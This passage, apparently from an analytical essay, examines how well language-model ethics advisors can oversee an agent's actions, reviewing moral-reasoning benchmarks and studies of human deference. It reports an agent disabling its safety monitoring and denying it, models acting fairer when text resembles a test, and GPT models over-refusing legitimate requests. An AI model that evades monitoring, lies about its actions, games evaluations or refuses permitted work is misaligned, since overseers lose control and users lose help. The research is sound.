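| Logical reasoning, including how considerations weigh against each other | 47.9% | 64.9% |
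| Helpful outcome | 50.1% | 73.0% |
| Harmless outcome | 81.1% | 85.1% |

A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before its answer. The trace averages given here come from the paper's table, where they match the individual models' scores. The paper's text gives lower averages, such as 41.5% for logical reasoning. For a hospital, the final answers matter more than the traces because the clinic manager would read the answers. Companies with closed models also tend to release only a summary of the trace.

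The high harmlessness score is weaker evidence of good reasoning than it seems, because in the climbing scenario both harmlessness criteria were negative and a model could meet them by saying nothing. The result for logical reasoning is more worrying, because an advisor has to connect facts to conclusions. In a scenario about an AI chess tutor, Gemini 2.5 Pro's trace never linked students' dependence on the tutor to worse tournament results, although GPT-5 mini's did.

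Models' results on four popular tests, including tests of mathematics and coding, were poor predictors of these scores. The correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22 for traces and from −0.12 to 0.43 for final answers. Larger models didn't reliably score higher than smaller ones from the same company.

The researchers also had experts write 500-word essays on 30 of the scenarios, reasoning as a trained philosopher would. Essays for opposite conclusions scored 53 and 55 on average, which suggests that the criteria don't favour one side. The models' final answers averaged 72, but they were perhaps 50% longer than the essays, and a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The higher average therefore isn't strong evidence that the models reasoned better than the experts. The experts' scores are also a reason not to read 72 as a mediocre mark.

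### Thirty scenarios for each framework

The theory part of MoReBench is the closest existing test of a framework advisor. It has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of the five frameworks from the waiting-list case. The experts wrote the criteria for each scenario strictly from within its framework. The model receives the scenario, the framework's name and a paragraph defining the framework, and must reason and decide according to that framework.

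| Framework | Traces: average (lowest to highest model) | Final answers: average (lowest to highest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian ethics | 65.9 (44.6 to 75.4) | 77.4 (70.4 to 81.3) |
| Act utilitarianism | 64.8 (33.3 to 79.0) | 76.0 (66.4 to 81.8) |
| Scanlon's contractualism | 62.6 (41.3 to 72.0) | 73.1 (62.9 to 79.4) |
| Virtue ethics | 58.0 (27.9 to 74.7) | 73.5 (63.6 to 78.5) |
| Gauthier's contractarianism | 56.7 (27.3 to 72.2) | 68.8 (55.0 to 78.3) |

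*MoReBench* suggests that models do best on Kantian ethics and utilitarianism because academic writing discusses them most, or because training on people's preferences indirectly rewards that kind of reasoning. Both explanations are plausible, and Gauthier's theory is the most obscure of the five frameworks.

The wide gaps between models come largely from the reasoning traces. The lowest trace scores all belong to Google's Gemini models, whose traces are summaries. In the final answers, the gap shrinks from 47 points to 15 for virtue ethics and from 45 to 23 for contractarianism. The lowest final-answer scores belong to two Claude models, which wrote less than half as much as the average model. A hospital that wants five short judgements may therefore get answers that score closer to those of the two Claude models, whichever model it uses.

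The differences between frameworks are statistically significant, but the test's sample is the 14 models. Each framework has its own 30 scenarios and its own criteria. If the contractarian scenarios were harder, or the experts who set their criteria stricter, every model would score lower on them and the difference would still be significant. If scores on single scenarios had a standard deviation of 15 points, two sets of 30 could differ by nearly 8 points by chance. The gap of about 9 points between Kantian ethics and contractarianism is just outside that range, but the 4-point gap between Kantian ethics and virtue ethics in the final answers is well within it.

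*MoReBench* also scores a Kantian answer only against Kantian criteria, so a model could earn many of the points with sensible remarks that any theory would endorse. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) avoids this by scoring every answer for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. An answer earns points for using a theory's standard, applying it to the situation and basing its conclusion on it, but none for naming the theory. In all three small open models that Xu and Sun tested, an instruction to use one framework raised that framework's score and lowered the other's. On scales from 0 to 1, the rise and fall added up to between 0.75 and 1. This is good evidence that a plain instruction changes the reasoning as well as the vocabulary, at least for the two frameworks that models know best. Explicit structure also seems to help more generally.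 Huang and colleagues cite a study by Chakraborty and colleagues in which prompts based on value systems and ethical theories made twelve open models more accurate and coherent.

Xu and Sun had no such success with steering vectors, which push a model towards a concept by adding a fixed adjustment to its internal activity as it writes. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors moved both scores in the same way and sometimes produced the same answer word for word. Both vectors consisted mostly of a general push to apply some ethical theory. A company could therefore sell a hospital an advisor whose "Kantian" and "utilitarian" settings do the same thing, and a test that scored only the requested theory might not reveal it.

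### Uneven skill in a side-by-side report

Suppose the hospital's advisor is good at Kantian ethics and utilitarianism but poor at contractarianism. A competent contractarian analysis of the waiting list leads to the condition about offering a lift. A poor one might instead approve on the utilitarian grounds that the punctual patients gain more than the others lose, or it might confuse Gauthier's theory with Scanlon's and object outright. The report would contain two approvals in the first case and four objections in the second. In both cases the manager would never read about the lift, which was the most practical idea.

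She would have trouble noticing, because a fluent paragraph about contractarianism looks much like a correct one. Giving every framework the same number of words is fairer in other ways, but it also makes the weak paragraph look as well founded as the rest.

Weak reasoning can change a model's verdict. MoReBench replaced three models' reasoning with an expert's argument for the opposite action, and the models then changed their choice in 81% to 92% of cases. When the expert's argument supported the action they had already chosen, they changed their choice in less than 10% of cases. The written reasoning evidently affects the decision, which is reassuring about the models' honesty. But it also means that a model's decisions as a contractarian will probably be bad if its contractarian arguments are.

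It is unclear how often this would happen, because the scores measure which considerations an answer includes, not whether a defender of the theory would accept its verdict. One model would probably write the whole report, so the spread within a single model matters to a buyer. GPT-5's scores for final answers differed by 5 points between its best and worst frameworks, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 18.

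If a model handles a framework badly, it would be better to leave that framework out and state the omission at the top of the advisor's report, or to use a different model that handles it well. Giving the framework less weight would bias the advisor towards Kantian and utilitarian conclusions because models have had more practice with those theories, which is no evidence that they are true.

### Marking the criteria

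Scores on the main benchmark may reflect the scoring criteria more than the models' ability. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that one open-ended answer is unlikely to mention everything relevant, so omissions don't prove incompetence. They instead asked models to write the criteria, as the human experts had done. An AI judge then measured what share of the human criteria, by weight, each model's list covered. On 100 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6%, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.6 89.0%. The models' ordinary answers to the same scenarios scored only 68 to 72.

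Small models did nearly as well, so this may be weaker evidence than it looks that models know what matters morally. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, captured 81.2%, and Mistral 7B captured 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhu and Lazar conclude that small models have the moral knowledge too, but it is at least as likely that the measure is too easy. Lists lose no points for extra items, and a broad item such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" could match several specific ones. A simple control would be to check how many of the criteria for one dilemma appear in a list written for a different dilemma. If 60% did, a capture rate of 89% would mean much less. Scores for the ordinary answers did distinguish the models, with the small ones scoring only 54 to 58.

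Models also listed considerations that the experts had left out. On 100 scenarios chosen to favour the experts, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only the expert had made, a ratio of 2.26. However, 2,559 of the models' points concerned practical wisdom or framing, such as linking the reasoning to the conclusion. Without that category, the ratio falls to about 1.6. The experts were slightly ahead on consequences. In one scenario, a journalist is asked to celebrate a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. Only the expert pointed out that another journalist might write the piece anyway and that the other band members may be blameless. GPT-5.4 suggested consulting an editor. A manager could use both kinds of help, but only the expert's points might change a verdict.

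Zhu and Lazar also object to the wording of the criteria. *MoReBench* told its experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged 44% of 11,450 criteria as breaking this rule and rewrote them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. For example, one criterion required an answer to explain that refusing medication leaves the therapist with an unclear path forward. The new version requires it to address the practical implications of refusing, including for future treatment. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

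There is a good case that many criteria were too narrow. Three AI judges from different companies all found the human criteria less general than those written by models. But GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three, and the judges unanimously failed only 24% of a sample of the human criteria. AI judges may also prefer the way AI models write criteria.

The revised test has become too easy to be much use to a buyer. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. General wording in the criteria can also remove the point that an overseer has to catch. An expert marking answers about the waiting list might check whether they consider that patients have no transport. If the criterion were only that answers consider patients' circumstances, a report could pass without mentioning the buses.

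After this reanalysis, the original scores are weak evidence that models are bad at moral reasoning. Zhu and Lazar say that nobody can tell what a score of 60 means without a human comparison, but the philosophers' essays provide a partial comparison, and it favours the models. The finding that model size predicts little still stands, and the results for small models strengthen it. The doubt about logic also stands, because Zhu and Lazar accept that criteria of this kind can't test whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning before it.

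The check covered only the 500 public scenarios from the main benchmark, so it also leaves the uneven scores across frameworks unchanged, though nobody has checked those scores in the same way. The experts on the theory part worked under the same rule about generality and may have broken it as often. If the experts on contractarianism wrote more narrowly than the experts on Kant, some of the gap between the scores for those two frameworks comes from differences between the experts.

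Zhu and Lazar also report the most recent scores. On the original criteria, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.6 and GPT-5.4 70.2, all below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro at 75.1. Newer models have superseded all of these, and none of the current leaders seems to have a published score on MoReBench, let alone on its theory part. The current leaders may well be much better at applying the frameworks, but the existing criteria probably wouldn't show it.

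### Options that nobody submitted

Suggesting a minibus helps the patients without transport more than any verdict on the reordering. MoReBench's dilemmas end in a choice between two actions, so they reveal little about whether models can think of a third. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 307 dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on situations facing AI agents. To each dilemma they added a compromise that keeps something from both sides and a "reframed" option that brings in a new principle, an overlooked stakeholder, or a different time scale or institution. For the waiting list, a compromise might move only the patients who decline a lift, and a reframed option might send a doctor to a clinic nearer the patients' homes.

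When all four options were available, people and most of the 15 models chose the compromise most often. The exception was dilemmas about safety and security, where both added options were unpopular.

Choi and colleagues also compared alternatives written by three models head-to-head with ones written by people. The models' compromises won 57% to 58% of the time, and the human ones 29%. The models' reframed options won 54% to 68% of the time, and the human ones 24%. Philosophy specialists then checked the reframed options against deontological, utilitarian and virtue-ethical checklists, and all three models scored higher than the human writers on each. GPT-5 scored 93, 85 and 89 out of 100, respectively, while the human writers scored 77, 74 and 73.

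The human writers were graduate students or held graduate degrees, but they weren't necessarily ethicists or familiar with how a clinic works. GPT-5's reframed options were the most popular overall but did no better than the human ones on feasibility, and those of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 did worse. Nobody had to carry out any of these ideas, and an option that is easy to propose, such as a minibus, may be hard for a hospital to staff.

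The study gives reason for caution about having the same advisor suggest alternatives and approve them. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. The models chose them 41% of the time when a person had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, which may explain part of the gap. But people's choices hardly differed between the sets, so the models may well favor AI-written proposals. In the hospital, the scheduling agent's proposals would also be AI-written, and an advisor that favored such proposals would judge them too leniently.

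### The same cases under every framework

A fair test of framework-by-framework judgement would have the model judge every case under all five frameworks. In the waiting-list case, the description would state the missing transport, because the test measures reasoning within a theory, not whether a model would notice the problem unprompted. For each theory, three philosophers who defend it would first decide which verdicts are faithful to it and which facts a faithful argument must use. The Kantians might accept either an objection or a qualified approval, but would reject any argument based on the number of slots filled.

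Judges would then score each answer under all five theories, as Xu and Sun did for two, without knowing which theory the model had been told to use. A contractarian answer that scored higher on the utilitarian criteria than on the contractarian ones would fail, even if it was sensible. Philosophers would also write answers of the same length as the models', and the judges would score both sets together.

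A test of how well models reason within moral frameworks depends as much on the choice of cases as on the marking. In most textbook dilemmas, a Kantian would object and a utilitarian would approve, so a model that always gave those two answers would appear to apply both theories correctly. The test therefore needs many cases in which the theories agree, including ordinary proposals that none of them would oppose.

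It would also need to be larger than the theory part of MoReBench. If the difference between a model's scores under two frameworks has a standard deviation of 20 points across cases, detecting an average gap of 5 points takes about 125 cases at the usual significance level and power. That is about four times as many as MoReBench has for each framework. Having three philosophers for each theory would require 1,875 expert assessments, which is manageable given that experts in the field have already written 23,018 criteria.

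## Whether test scores predict reliable checking of real actions

An advisor could do well on a test that states that the patients have no transport, and still approve the scheduling agent's reordering of the waiting list because the agent's description doesn't mention transport. The advisor's skill with Kant or Scanlon makes no difference until it suspects that a fact is missing.

Most tests of moral ability in language models are limited because they use cases in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) found this in almost all of the 69 papers it surveyed from 2020 to 2025. Fifty-two papers compared the model's verdicts with a supposedly right answer, such as an expert's or a crowd's. Only 13 tested whether a prompt can steer a model from one moral outlook to another, a switch that a framework advisor has to make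 several times in each report. Only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information.

The survey counted only one paper that required a model to find the relevant facts in a raw stream of information, the study of text games by Hendrycks and colleagues. Even in that study, the artificial conscience that judged each command received only that command as input. The survey's searches ended in July 2025, before MoReBench was released, but MoReBench's scenarios are also ready-made dilemmas.

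### The waiting list as a test question

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, describe how a typical test case shows readers which details matter. Its writer keeps the relevant details and cuts the rest, uses loaded verbs such as "steal" or "save", and usually ends by asking what someone should do. Readers also assume that every detail in a short story is there for a reason.

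A test question about the waiting list might read: "A hospital wants to fill empty slots by sending patients who have no transport to the back of the queue. Should it?" Almost any current model would see the problem. A log of the same event would contain several hundred patient numbers, their appointment dates, a code for missed appointments and a command that changes the patients' priority, but no question and no words that suggest unfairness.

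As a hypothetical example, suppose the material the advisor receives contains the crucial fact for 60% of harmful actions, the advisor notices that fact 90% of the time, and it objects 90% of the time when it notices. It then catches 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 49%, of harmful actions. A test that supplies the facts measures only the last step, so the advisor scores 90%. Perfect reasoning would raise the share caught to 54%. Including the crucial fact for 90% of harmful actions would instead raise it to 73%.

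### Facts among irrelevant details

Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments on moral sensitivity. In each, a group of lay people and six models from 2024 and early 2025 read 12 short stories. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, gave reasons, reached a conclusion and identified what other information would help. Almost 600 other people then compared pairs of answers.

The first experiment used stories from published tests, while the second used new ones with no loaded language and plenty of irrelevant detail. In one of the new stories, a volunteer for a cat rescue inspects a family's home. The text mentions the weather, a passing train and barking dogs, and that the three children are thin and have holes in their clothes. The volunteer reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw.

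The table gives the estimated chance that a judge preferred the model's list of morally relevant features to the lay person's. The percentages are converted from the paper's log-odds estimates.

| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
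| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Four models beat the lay people on the published stories, but none did on the new ones, where three did worse than the lay people. But even Claude, which did worst, would have won about two comparisons in five. The lay people also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several lay answers to each story but used each model's first answer. Professional philosophers in the second experiment did no better than the lay people. Perhaps noticing what matters takes no training in ethics, or perhaps the judges, who were members of the public, could not tell the difference.

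The two experiments used different stories, so the irrelevant details may not explain the whole reversal. One of the researchers now thinks that 12 stories were too few. *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (Lazar, 2026) describes a larger test with 1,000 cases. Models listed the morally relevant features of each case before and after the researchers added irrelevant details, a surrounding chat or other distractions. The lists hardly changed. A very small model failed badly on the altered versions, so the distractions were not trivial. Lazar concludes that moral sensitivity in short texts is basically solved, though he accepts that the test may not be discriminating enough.

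This is good evidence that noise no longer confuses capable models much. It is weaker evidence that they notice everything important, because the baseline was each model's own list for the clean case, so a feature that the model missed both times would count as stability. The models were also told to list morally relevant features, which implies that there are some to find. An advisor that checks thousands of routine changes gets no such hint.

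Another weakness appears when a model has to infer the relevant fact. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) kept each dilemma the same but replaced the explicit label for a person's demographic group with clues. Harmful decisions rose by 4.4 percentage points, and the increase persisted when the models inferred the group correctly. They call this "performative compliance", because the models were fairer when the text looked like a fairness test. A hospital's files are more likely to mention a patient's cancelled bus than to label the patient as lacking transport.

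### Verdicts that change when the facts do not

An overseer should also give the same verdict on the same action. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues tested this in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) by placing an irrelevant story or picture before a moral question. The 60 distractors were split evenly among pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones, such as a story describing a foul smell. The tests that used stories covered GPT-4.1 and three small open models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

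Unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 chose the right action by an average of 30 percentage points on questions with a clearly right answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. They raised the probability that Gemma 3 called other people's everyday behaviour "wrong" by 48 points. In hard dilemmas, the stories shifted the models' answers by 10 to 21 points on average.

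The effects on GPT-4.1 were consistently smaller, so current leading models may be much less affected. The 30-point drop was measured against having no story, whereas the largest drop on those clear-cut questions was 9 points when compared with a neutral story, so much of the effect probably came from adding text of any kind. This still matters for a hospital, whose files are full of unrelated text. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and in a smaller check on one model, neither did letting it reason before answering.

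*Incoherent by Design?*, from August 2026, tested whether AI models stay consistent within a single ethical stance. The researchers wrote three prompts for each combination of four scenarios and three ethical frameworks, and three small open models answered all 36. In one scenario, someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death. The researchers used another AI model to help turn the answers into logical statements, then checked pairs of answers for contradictions.

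The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%, but that maximum comes from one scenario, the lie to the mother, judged by deontology. The paper's tables imply contradictions in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology (25%), 7 of 36 for utilitarianism (19%) and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics (8%). The averages the paper gives for utilitarianism (22%) and virtue ethics (about 14%) don't match its tables.

Even these rates may be too high. The prompts argued for different sides instead of just rewording the question. One stressed that the lie breaks a universal duty to tell the truth, and another that honesty would breach the duty to protect a vulnerable person. In one case counted as a conflict, a model first said that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, then that it depends on weighing honesty against harm. Most readers would probably find those answers compatible. But the result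 still matters for oversight, because the scheduling agent writes the description and could present its plan as fairness to punctual patients.

*Right vs. Right* (2024), which used dilemmas where both options are defensible, provides better evidence on rewording. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, the leading models at the time gave consistent answers across different wordings of a dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time.

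Lazar reports a newer test of whether a model's judgements fit together. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, making the feature that mattered steadily stronger. The models ranked these versions correctly about 97% of the time. A coherent model should then choose the stronger versions more often when it compares each one with an unrelated statement. The best models scored between 70% and 80% on this, and a model without the usual later training scored 10%. An advisor with this fault might object to moving 30 patients down the list but accept moving 300. Coherence was also lower on statements unlike those in the models' alignment training, which is worrying because real agents do many things that no trainer foresaw.

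Scores also vary by language. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in six languages. In one dataset, native speakers of each language had supplied the judgements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with those judgements was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Noisier human judgements in some languages might explain part of the gap. The explanations also varied. One model's were mostly utilitarian in five of the languages and mostly deontological in Hindi.

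The evidence is mixed. MINT Lab notes that an earlier study of trolley problems in 107 languages found no strong inequality between languages. The largest model that Farid and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, and leading closed models may do better. But a hospital whose patients write in Arabic or Hindi should measure the advisor's errors in those languages separately, because a good average across all languages could hide poor checking of decisions about those patients.

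### Performance and competence

These failures raise the question of what a high score shows. In a *Nature* paper of February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Haas and colleagues describe three obstacles to testing for competence.

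*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) summarises the facsimile problem as the possibility that a model may imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. Models are trained on the standard dilemmas and the published commentary on them, so a good answer may reflect recall more than judgement. Haas and colleagues want to test models with adversarial questions that are absent from any model's training data.

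Moral multidimensionality is the problem that many moral and non-moral considerations affect a decision, and their importance depends on context. An article in the UAB Reporter (2026), published by the university of Joshua May, who co-wrote the paper, gives an example. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that only the relevant ones change the answer.

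Moral norms vary between cultures and between areas of life, so no single answer key suits a model that people use worldwide. A framework advisor partly avoids this problem of pluralism by reporting several verdicts, but its designers still need a standard for deciding which objections are false alarms.

Tests of context should catch a failure Lazar describes, in which models defer to rules whether or not the rules are justified. He and his colleagues asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, and included control cases in which refusing was justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in every condition. Grok made the opposite error, helping with many of the harmful requests, while Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better. An advisor that defers to rules as the GPT models did might approve the reordering because the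 hospital has an attendance policy, and object to a receptionist who bends the policy for a stranded patient.

The obvious reply to Haas and colleagues is that a checker may not need competence if its error rates are known. Screening tests involve no understanding of disease, but doctors use them because researchers have measured how many cases they miss and how many healthy people they flag. If an advisor caught 90% of harmful scheduling changes and objected to 1% of harmless ones, the hospital could decide whether it was worth having without knowing whether it understands why the changes are harmful.

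This reply is convincing for a steady stream of similar actions, such as changes to appointments, but much weaker for an agent that does something new every week. An error rate applies to the kind of action it was measured on, and it may change when the hospital updates either model or when the agent learns which descriptions get approval. Haas and colleagues argue that evidence of competence is probably the best evidence of reliable performance at scale. That seems right for unfamiliar actions, which have no track record.

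The reply also suits a gate better than an advisory report, because a gate only has to stop the right actions. A clinic manager who reads a report has to answer the advisor's reasons, and if those reasons had nothing to do with how the model reached its verdict, her answer would address the wrong point. None of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether a model's reasons were connected to its verdict, although MoReBench later found that swapping a model's reasoning usually changed its decision.

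### The agent's own account

Error rates also depend on who describes the action. An advisor that reads only the agent's summary may know even less than the agent does. The scheduling agent never learned about the transport, but another agent might know about it and leave it out because it seemed irrelevant to filling slots. An agent can also say something false. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*).

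A partial remedy is to let the advisor read a log of the agent's actions, recorded by software that the agent cannot edit. Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to test models on such material, including the data that agents act on and the traces of their reasoning and actions. A log would expose false denials and vague summaries. For example, if the agent summarized its action as "improve attendance", the advisor could see that the command moves 300 patients.

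But the missing transport would not have appeared in a log. To find out about it, the advisor would need to search the patients' messages to the clinic or ask somebody. Models are reasonably good at suggesting what to ask. When Kilov and colleagues asked what further information might matter, four of the six models did better than the lay people on the published stories, and Gemini 1.5 Flash still did better on the new ones.

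But the researchers had asked for those suggestions. It would be easy to make every report list the missing facts, but the manager would soon stop reading lists that all said "consider the patients' circumstances". The useful skill is recognising when an unknown fact could change the verdict and is worth a delay. For the reordering, a few phone calls would have been enough to find out. Snoswell and colleagues call this skill judging the moral value of information, and think only one of the 69 papers was on the right track in testing it.

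### Planted violations in real logs

The way to settle whether an advisor can check real actions is to test it on real actions. Lazar suggests using logs from working agents in which something morally relevant is known to have happened, and seeing whether a model that monitors them finds it. For the hospital, researchers could copy several months of scheduling logs and plant violations in the copies, so that no patient came to harm. Receptionists and patients' representatives would help to write the violations, because they know how scheduling goes wrong. The planted cases would differ in where the advisor could find the decisive fact:

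- The agent's summary states it.
- Only the raw log contains it.
- Only other hospital records contain it, such as messages from patients.
- The raw log contains it, and the agent's summary contradicts it.

The advisor would receive the same input as in real use, with no sign that it was being tested. Each violation would be paired with a harmless version that differed in one fact. For example, the patients at the end of the list might have asked for later appointments. An advisor that objected to both versions would have learned to object to any reordering, without identifying what made the violation wrong.

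If the advisor misses about 10% of violations, measuring that rate to within three percentage points takes about 385 planted cases of each kind, or 1,540 in all. False alarms have to be rare, so measuring them takes a larger sample, roughly 9,500 ordinary actions to measure a rate of about 1% to within 0.2 points. People would need to review only the hundred or so actions the advisor objected to, mixed with others so that reviewers could not tell which ones it had flagged.

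The researchers should run the same logs through the same model with a plain instruction to flag anything that might harm someone. If the model then caught as many violations with no more false alarms, the frameworks would add explanation but no protection. The researchers should also report results separately for each kind of planted case. Suppose an advisor caught 95% of violations when the summary stated the relevant fact, but 20% when only patients' messages contained it. It would be a good check on honest, well-informed agents but a poor one on the scheduling agent.

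Planted cases cover only the harms somebody thought of. Once the advisor was in use, the hospital could also audit a random sample of the actions the advisor had approved and phone the patients affected. If one action in a hundred were unacceptable and the advisor missed half of those, a sample of 1,000 approved actions would include about five violations. That is too few to estimate a rate precisely, but some might be of a kind nobody had planted, and the researchers could add those to the next round of tests.

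## How people respond to moral advice from AI

An advisory design needs the clinic manager to take the advisor's reports seriously and still judge for herself, and experiments on moral advice from AI give mixed evidence that people do this. If she ignored the reports, the advisor would achieve nothing, even if it caught every planted violation. If she followed every report without thinking, the advisor would have a veto in practice, although nobody had decided to give it one.

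### Contradictory advice about a trolley

The best-known experiment is now mostly of historical interest because it used ChatGPT two weeks after its release. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked the chatbot whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. ChatGPT generated arguments for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others. Each participant read one of six answers and then judged one of two versions of the trolley problem. In the switch version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the bridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger in front of it.

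The advice influenced participants' judgements in both versions, and in the bridge version it reversed the majority view. Attributing the answer to ChatGPT rather than to an unnamed moral advisor made little difference. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. Many of them may have been right, so that figure alone is weak evidence that they failed to discount the advice. However, the judgements they said they would have made without it also differed depending on which advice they had read, which would not have happened if they had been able to discount it.

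Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could identify the advice and its source. Leaving out people who skimmed probably makes the advice look more influential than it would be among all readers. The participants also had no way to check the facts of the study's trolley problems, whereas a clinic manager can ring a patient.

Later studies found similar effects. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in which ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, although it did not change some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgement of the switch version of the trolley problem after reading a model's counterarguments, and 37% did so for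 the bridge version. Nobody in that study received counterarguments from a person, so the effect may have little to do with AI.

### Advice with and without reasons

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, tested whether giving reasons makes advice more convincing in a study of 1,269 people. ChatGPT's advice influenced their judgements whether or not it included reasons, and they accepted it no more readily when it did. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral advisor. Readers who weigh arguments should find advice with good reasons more convincing than advice with none. The published version, *Justification optional*, suggests that people accept advice because it offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

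Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that giving reasons did make an AI more persuasive. They gave 165 people in Russia a series of moral dilemmas. Some participants joined a video call with six actors and, before answering, heard four of them agree on an unpopular answer. Others heard the same answers from a supposed AI, actually recordings in a robotic voice, with or without a sentence or two of ethical justification. The AI with reasons swayed people about as much as the human majority did, and clearly more than the AI without reasons. In 56% of answers, people who had heard the actors said one thing aloud and wrote another on their private form. This almost never happened with the AI, so its influence probably didn't come only from a wish to fit in.

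However, the paper's description of its measure is confusing. It counts people as conforming if their answers were close to responses "derived from" those of the uninfluenced control group, which makes sense only if the researchers had first reversed those responses. The two experiments' results may also differ because Venerina and colleagues' AI gave one strange answer after another. Some participants who heard no reasons concluded that the system needed more training, which people would be less likely to conclude from a single piece of advice from ChatGPT.

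Reasons did not make people harder to sway in either experiment. Research on other decision aids has found similar results. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), explanations do not reliably stop people from following wrong outputs, and sometimes increase deference by making the outputs look more authoritative. Five well-written paragraphs of moral reasoning may therefore make a mistaken report harder to resist. To find out whether readers weigh the reasons, researchers would have to compare how they respond to good and bad reasons for the same recommendation.

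### Opposing recommendations

The obvious defence of a framework advisor against this criticism is that its report contains opposing arguments. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) argues for tools that supply evidence for and against a person's own judgement, instead of systems that "recommend and defend" an answer. No study yet seems to have directly compared a single recommendation with a balanced report on the same case, though a few come close.

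In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an assistant, either a robot or a person. The cadets then judged a war dilemma on a five-point scale, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 cadets changed their answers. It then recommended minimising civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original answer. The robot and the human had almost the same influence.

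Tossell and colleagues conclude that designers should present competing values at the same time. This seems sensible, but their study did not test it, because no group received both recommendations together. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the change in participants' answers may have come from being asked again. It does show a risk in delivering verdicts one by one. A manager who received the utilitarian approval on Monday and the Kantian objection on Tuesday might simply follow the more recent one.

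Choi (2026), in *AI Use Conditions and Perspective Diversity in Ethical Decision-Making*, asked 29 people whether a company should tell customers about a defect in its product. One group had to consult an AI, one could choose to, and one was not allowed to. Those who had to use it mentioned an average of 2.3 kinds of perspective, such as legal or technical ones, compared with 0.87 in each of the other groups. They did not raise significantly more arguments against their own position, and all three groups mostly reached the same conclusion. This is very weak evidence, because Choi recruited the groups separately and the participants may have been repeating perspectives the AI had listed. But the pattern is plausible, and it would be disappointing for oversight, because a manager could mention fairness, law and public trust without asking whether her plan was wrong.

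An AI that argues the other side may not help either. In the group discussions described in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), people backed up or qualified more of their claims when a supportive AI took part, but a contrarian AI made no difference.

People seem willing to hear disagreement from an advisor who shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 121 people to choose among three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas. The first advisor reasoned from the participant's values and recommended the option those values favoured. The second recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third reasoned from the participant's values but recommended the opposite option. People chose the third advisor most often, 40% of the time. But Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from a questionnaire,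 so some participants may have chosen the third advisor because they agreed with its conclusion.

If the finding holds, a manager who cares most about punctuality might listen to an objection based on fairness to punctual patients but ignore one based on Kant's ethics.

### High ratings and low trust

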